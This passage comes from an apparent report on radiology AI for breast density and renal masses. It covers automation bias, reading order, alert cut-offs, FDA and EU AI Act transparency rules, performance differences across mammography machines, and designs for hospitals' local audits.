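Ghassemi and colleagues criticize explanations added to a black box, while Cynthia Rudin argues for models that are interpretable themselves. The clear cell likelihood score is interpretable because a radiologist can check each finding against the scan. This avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations, but correct findings can still point to the wrong tumour type, so the score also needs validation.

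Pesapane suggests using heat maps in a more limited way, as "a prompt to look again, never as reassurance". This fits the evidence better than treating them as a justification. But radiologists can't easily choose to be influenced only in that way, and readers in the Milan study still followed more than one in six pieces of wrong advice with the maps on the screen. Jackson and colleagues similarly want researchers to aim for "appropriate trust", meaning that clinicians accept advice only when they should. That is a good goal for an experiment, but clinicians would still need a way to know which advice to accept.

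The case for validation is stronger for renal masses than for breast density, because pathology can show whether a "benign" answer was correct, while validation of density can only measure agreement with other readers. For density, a radiologist may learn more from an outline of the tissue the program counted as dense and the percentage it calculated.

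## Reading order, disclosure rules and checks after installation

A hospital can limit the harm from the software's wrong answers even if its radiologists can't spot every one. The hospital decides when radiologists see the software's answer, and it can measure how well the software works on the hospital's own patients and machines.

### When the radiologist sees the answer

Showing the software's answer first is probably fastest, and reading time fell in the CureMetrix density experiment. But the hospital never learns what the radiologist would have decided alone, so it can't tell independent agreement from copying.

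Alternatively, the radiologist can record a reading before seeing the software's answer, then revise it if necessary. Pesapane calls this the least resource-intensive protection against anchoring. The reading system has to lock the first reading, or a hurried radiologist could look at the software's result before recording it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that radiologists in the Swedish MASAI trial read each examination without the software's marks and then with them. The trial tested this order together with sorting examinations for one or two readers, so its good results don't show how much the order contributed.

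A hospital that keeps both readings can count how often radiologists revise the first one after seeing the software's output. Suppose they revise 30 of 1,000 readings, and later results show that 20 revisions corrected an error and 10 introduced one. The hospital gains 10 correct readings overall, but it can also identify the 10 patients whose readings became wrong, which it could not do from the final reports alone.

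Having radiologists record their own reading before they see the AI's advice doesn't stop harmful revisions. In the Milan experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice about as often in this order as when they saw the advice first.

A stricter rule would let the software add findings to the first reading but not remove them. A radiologist who had recorded a suspicious mass could dismiss it only with a colleague's agreement. This would protect against wrongly dismissing cancers that the radiologist had found alone, but it would also keep some false alarms that the software had correctly cleared. The rule would not help if the radiologist searched less carefully the first time, knowing that the software's results would follow.

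The software can also act as a separate second reader. It and the radiologist each give a result without seeing the other's, and a colleague or a consensus conference settles any disagreement. This keeps the software's result from influencing the radiologist's reading, but the people who settle disagreements can still defer to the software. If the radiologist and the software both miss a cancer, no one reviews the images again.

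This arrangement can add a lot of work. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran iCAD's cancer-detection program on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. Two radiologists had already read each mammogram, and 6.3% had gone to a consensus conference because at least one radiologist saw something abnormal. The software flagged 12.7%, even with the cut-offs that suited it best. The software might replace one of the two readers, but the conference would have at least twice as many cases.

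For density, the same approach would mean asking a second radiologist to settle each disagreement over whether a breast is dense. At Massachusetts General Hospital, the network disagreed with the radiologists' original reports in 13% of cases, which would mean 130 second opinions per 1,000 mammograms. Checking a random sample seems more sensible, given that workload and the lack of an independent truth about whether a breast is dense.

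### Fewer alerts and more silent misses

A hospital can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the software flags an image. Blum and colleagues simulated this with iCAD's scores, which run from 0 to 100. These are the results for the 11,773 mammograms from Siemens machines:

| Cut-off | Mammograms flagged | Cancers found by radiologists that the software also flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 23.5% | 60 of 62 |
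| 37 | 12.9% | 58 of 62 |

The higher cut-off removed about 1,250 flags but made the software miss two more cancers. Radiologists had found both without AI, so these misses would matter only if they changed how radiologists read the images. In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, the median reader's detection fell by almost half when the software missed a cancer. At that rate, radiologists would overlook about one of the two.

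Missing one cancer to spare 1,250 women a false alarm might be reasonable, since false alarms can lead to recalls and biopsies. The hospital can't judge this from the software's accuracy alone, because the outcome also depends on how readers behave when the software flags nothing. That behavior may change as they get used to fewer flags.

### Training on the software's mistakes

The Thai radiologists who had used chest X-ray software for four years had identified many of its common mistakes on their own. A hospital could teach new users faster by collecting examples of such mistakes in a practice set. For Quantra, the set might include breasts with pacemakers, implants or overlying calcifications. For a renal classifier, it should include oncocytomas and very small masses. The set also needs cases the software got right, because readers who practise only on errors may learn to reject everything.

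The evidence that training works is mostly indirect. Experienced readers resisted wrong advice better in several experiments, but years of practice are not the same as a short course. Warning people also seems insufficient, since wrong estimates swayed the junior residents in the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues even when the residents had doubts. A hospital could test its own course by giving readers practice cases that include known software errors, both before and after the course.

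Radiologists also need to find out whether they were right when they disagreed with the software. For a renal mass, the feedback can come from pathology, and for density, from colleagues who grade the mammogram without seeing the earlier answers. Reviewing only disagreements would leave out wrong answers that the radiologist accepted, so the feedback should include some cases of agreement, although all this takes time away from reading scans.

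### US rules

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, software must meet all four conditions explained in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Another is that the software doesn't acquire, process or analyze a medical image. A density program that showed every step of its calculation or a fully interpretable renal classifier would therefore still be a regulated device.

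The exemption can cover software that works from a radiologist's written findings. The FDA's example is a program that turns those findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation for the clinician to review. The agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such a program, but it would still oversee one that also measured something on the image. By the same reasoning, a calculator for the clear cell likelihood score could probably avoid regulation if the radiologist typed in each finding, but not if the calculator measured the tumour's brightness itself.

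The guidance lists what clinicians need for an independent review:

- the intended patients and the required inputs
- a plain-language account of how the software works
- the data behind it, in enough detail to judge whether they resemble the clinician's own patients
- validation results, including groups in which performance is untested or varies widely
- anything unusual about the current case, such as missing or corrupted data

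This would be a good specification for a density display, but the FDA only recommends it, and only for software seeking the exemption. The agency considers software for urgent decisions unsuitable for the exemption because clinicians are unlikely to have time for a proper review. It also warns that automation bias is a particular danger when time is short, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*.

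FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* sets out separate, non-binding principles agreed with the Canadian and British regulators. They encourage makers to disclose known failure modes, confidence intervals and patient groups that were underrepresented in the data, and to explain how a hospital can test the software locally. Makers should also explain how the software reached an output when this information is "available and easily understood". Such an explanation may not be available for a deep network.

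### What public summaries reveal

Summaries of cleared devices show how makers tested their density software. The table combines the entry for MammoScreen BD on Innolitics, a site that republishes FDA records, with those for WRDensity in Innolitics' *WRDensity by Whiterabbit.ai*, Transpara Density in Innolitics (2023) and densityai in Innolitics (2020):

| Program | Examinations | Reference | Kappa, four categories | Kappa, two groups |
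|---|---|---|---|---|
| MammoScreen BD | 2,145 | Five radiologists | 0.89 to 0.93 | 0.85 in one test |
| WRDensity | 871 | Five radiologists | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Transpara Density | 800 | Eight radiologists | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| densityai | 796 | More than one radiologist | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Transpara Density seems to have agreed least with the readers, but the figures may not be comparable. It chose the same category as the readers in 70.8% of cases, which would normally give an unweighted kappa of about 0.6. The reported kappa of 0.74 must therefore be weighted to give partial credit for near misses, though perhaps less credit than the quadratic weights used for MammoScreen BD and WRDensity. Transpara Density disagreed with the readers on dense versus non-dense in 11.1% of cases. In the United States, such a disagreement would affect the wording of the patient's summary.

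The evidence for the first three programs came only from bench testing, in which the makers ran the software on stored examinations. Such tests can't show how often a radiologist would accept a wrong grade.

Software can also change after clearance. According to Innolitics, MammoScreen BD's clearance includes a plan for future modifications that requires a new version to achieve a quadratic-weighted kappa above 0.85 on GE mammograms. A new version could pass while agreeing with radiologists less than the current one, so hospitals should test each update.

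Public summaries are less useful for renal masses. IRISeg's clearance covers surgical planning. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage* describes a program that checks abdominal CT scans for seven urgent conditions, including a swollen kidney (hydronephrosis) but not renal masses.

A lung program that the FDA cleared in January 2026 is a closer model for a renal classifier. It compares a nodule found by chance on CT with a database of known nodules and gives a similarity score to help clinicians assess cancer risk, according to Innolitics' *RevealAI-Lung* (2026).

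### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an outside body's approval before sale.

The transparency rules on the European Commission's *Article 13* page require makers to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must also give results for particular groups of people "when appropriate" and describe the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable". The article doesn't require a heat map or any other particular explanation. Where relevant, the instructions must also cover how hospitals should collect and interpret the system's logs.

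The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the AI Act's rules on human oversight. Makers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice unexpected performance, and disregard or reverse its output. The article also names automation bias, and makers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. The requirement that two people separately verify a result before anyone acts on it applies only to remote biometric identification, not to medical diagnosis.

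The experiment with junior residents suggests that meeting the awareness rule with a warning in the manual would do little to reduce automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on makers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital can undermine a well-designed product by showing the software's answer first or giving radiologists too little time. Article 14 does let makers specify measures for hospitals to carry out, which could include a locked first reading.

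Neither article applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, so some density programs could stay outside these rules for years. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, makers and users must comply by 2 August 2030. The clause doesn't specify whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

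The device industry had wanted to meet the AI requirements through existing medical-device law alone. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) notes that the negotiations exempted industrial AI but not medical devices. The law firm Taylor Wessing also considers the question settled. However, the European Parliament (2025) lists a proposal to simplify device law that also concerns the list of product laws the AI Act relies on, so the arrangement could change again.

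### One program on three makes of machine

The Swiss programme used Siemens, Philips and GE mammography machines. Blum and colleagues compared a single cut-off for all three with the best cut-off for each:

| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 |
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Median score, cancers found by radiologists | 75 | 28 | 74 |
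| Flagged with a cut-off of 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Those cancers not flagged | 2 of 62 | 12 of 33 | 2 of 20 |
| Machine's own cut-off | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged with that cut-off | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Those cancers not flagged | 4 of 62 | 8 of 33 | 2 of 20 |

Philips mammograms still scored about 10 points lower than the others after the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other factors, so differences between the women don't explain the low scores. A radiologist who was used to cancers scoring around 75 on Siemens images could easily dismiss a cancer that scored 28 on a Philips image.

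Setting separate cut-offs for Philips and Siemens images made flagging more efficient. On Philips images, the lower cut-off found four more cancers with about 200 extra flags, or 50 per cancer. On Siemens images, the higher cut-off avoided more than 600 flags for each additional cancer missed. Overall, the software flagged almost a third fewer mammograms and found two more cancers.

These gains may be smaller in new patients, because the researchers chose and tested the cut-offs on the same mammograms. The comparison also favours the radiologists, because they had found 115 of the 130 cancers themselves. The other 15 were diagnosed within a year of screening, and the software flagged 10 of them with either set of cut-offs.

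Blum and colleagues judge that the software performs poorly on Philips images even with a separate cut-off. That may be right, but the sensitivity of 77% is based on 35 cancers and has a confidence interval of 60% to 90%. The software also flagged Philips mammograms at only half the rate of GE ones, so an even lower cut-off might have found more cancers. The method for choosing cut-offs gave equal weight to sensitivity and specificity, although a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm.

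An iCAD executive told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the difference in scores. Yet the software was licensed for all the machines in the study, and neither the programme nor its radiologists had known that the scores differed. Article 13 would require a maker to disclose such a problem if it was known or foreseeable, but a maker that hadn't tested its software on a machine might not know of the problem.

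### Local tests, override logs and drift

A hospital could have detected the Philips problem before knowing who had cancer. More than half of the Philips mammograms scored 3 or less, compared with about a quarter of the Siemens mammograms. Running the software on 200 stored mammograms from each machine would have shown the gap. The gap wouldn't have shown whether the software was missing cancers, but it would have been a good reason not to use the same cut-off for both machines.

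Measuring sensitivity takes much longer. Only 599 of the Swiss mammograms were in density category D. At the programme's average rate, these would include three or four cancers, far too few to show whether the software works in extremely dense breasts. A single hospital would need to pool its results with other hospitals or ask the manufacturer for results.

Users' experience is another reason to measure the benefit locally. In a survey of 215 breast radiologists, 34.7% of those using cancer-detection AI reported fewer recalls, while 59.3% of non-users expected fewer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*. The survey measured radiologists' impressions rather than actual recall counts. Cost was the most common barrier to adoption, so hospitals may be reluctant to pay for checks as well.

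Pesapane recommends writing a one-line entry whenever the radiologist's answer replaces the software's, or the reverse. The entry should include the software version, the scanner, both answers and the reason for the override. A cluster of overrides on one scanner could reveal a fault that nobody would notice from single cases.

An override log contains only the errors that someone noticed. If radiologists gradually stop questioning the software, overrides will fall and the software will seem to be improving. The hospital needs a sample of readings made without the software to tell whether it has improved or radiologists are just questioning it less.

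Performance can also drift after an update to the software or the mammography machine, or when the mix of patients changes. To check for changes in the software, a hospital can keep a fixed set of examinations and rerun them after each update. Since the images are the same, any difference in the results must come from the software. This test won't detect a change in the mammography machine, so the hospital also has to monitor results on new patients.

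### A monthly density audit

Suppose a clinic performs 1,500 screening mammograms a month. For 100 chosen at random, the system hides the software's density grade until the radiologist has recorded one. For the rest, it shows the grade first as usual. One month's results might look like this:

| Software's grade | Mammograms | Radiologist disagrees on dense or non-dense |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden at first | 100 | 12 (12%) |
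| Shown first | 1,400 | 28 (2%) |

If radiologists would have disagreed with 12% of the displayed grades had they not seen them, the clinic should expect 168 disagreements in the second row. The display may therefore have changed the results of about 140 women. The 12% comes from a small sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 20%, but even 6% is well above 2%.

This doesn't show that the 140 grades are wrong. Two colleagues could grade the 12 disputed mammograms and 12 undisputed ones without seeing any earlier grades. If they agree with the radiologist about as often as with the software on the disputed mammograms, those breasts are probably borderline. If they nearly always agree with the radiologist, and the software had usually graded those breasts as dense, its cut-off may be too low for that clinic. This would add 48 gradings a month.

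The clinic should also track the share of mammograms that the software calls dense on each machine. If the usual share for the whole clinic is 40%, chance will move a month's result by about 2.5 percentage points either way. A jump to 46% would be a reason to check whether there has been an update. If one machine has a consistently higher share than another, the clinic can pool several months of readings made with the software's grade hidden to see whether radiologists find the same difference. If they do, the difference probably comes from the patients.

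### A monthly audit for renal masses

A renal classifier needs a different audit, because pathology arrives late and many patients never have any. The hospital should save the software's answer on the day of the scan and group the results by that month, however long the pathology takes. Suppose the software assessed 30 masses in January, and by the end of July the hospital has these results:

| Software's label | Masses | Pathology: cancer | Pathology: benign | No pathology |
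|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 20 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Benign | 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

Among the 17 patients with pathology results, the software was right in 13, or 76%. But only one of the three tested "benign" labels was correct. Doctors may have tested those three masses because they looked suspicious, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the label was right for the other seven. The "benign" label was right for 8 of the 10 masses if all seven untested ones are benign, and for only 1 of the 10 if all seven are cancers. The audit should report this 10% to 80% range alongside the accuracy figure.

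More months of data would reduce the effect of chance but not this selection problem. Offering a biopsy to every patient with a "benign" label for a few months would reduce the selection problem, though some patients would decline, some biopsies would give no diagnosis, and each biopsy carries a small risk. Follow-up scans are safer than biopsies but less informative.

Each month, without waiting for pathology results, the hospital can count scans with a missing contrast phase, outlines that a radiologist corrected, and cases in which the radiologist overruled the software. It can also compare the share of "benign" labels across scanners. With 30 masses a month, that share will vary widely by chance, so several months of data are more informative than one.

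The most urgent cases are patients whose mass the software labelled benign and who have no biopsy or follow-up scan planned. In the January group, staff could check the seven untested patients by name in a few minutes and arrange a scan for anyone the hospital discharged because of the label.
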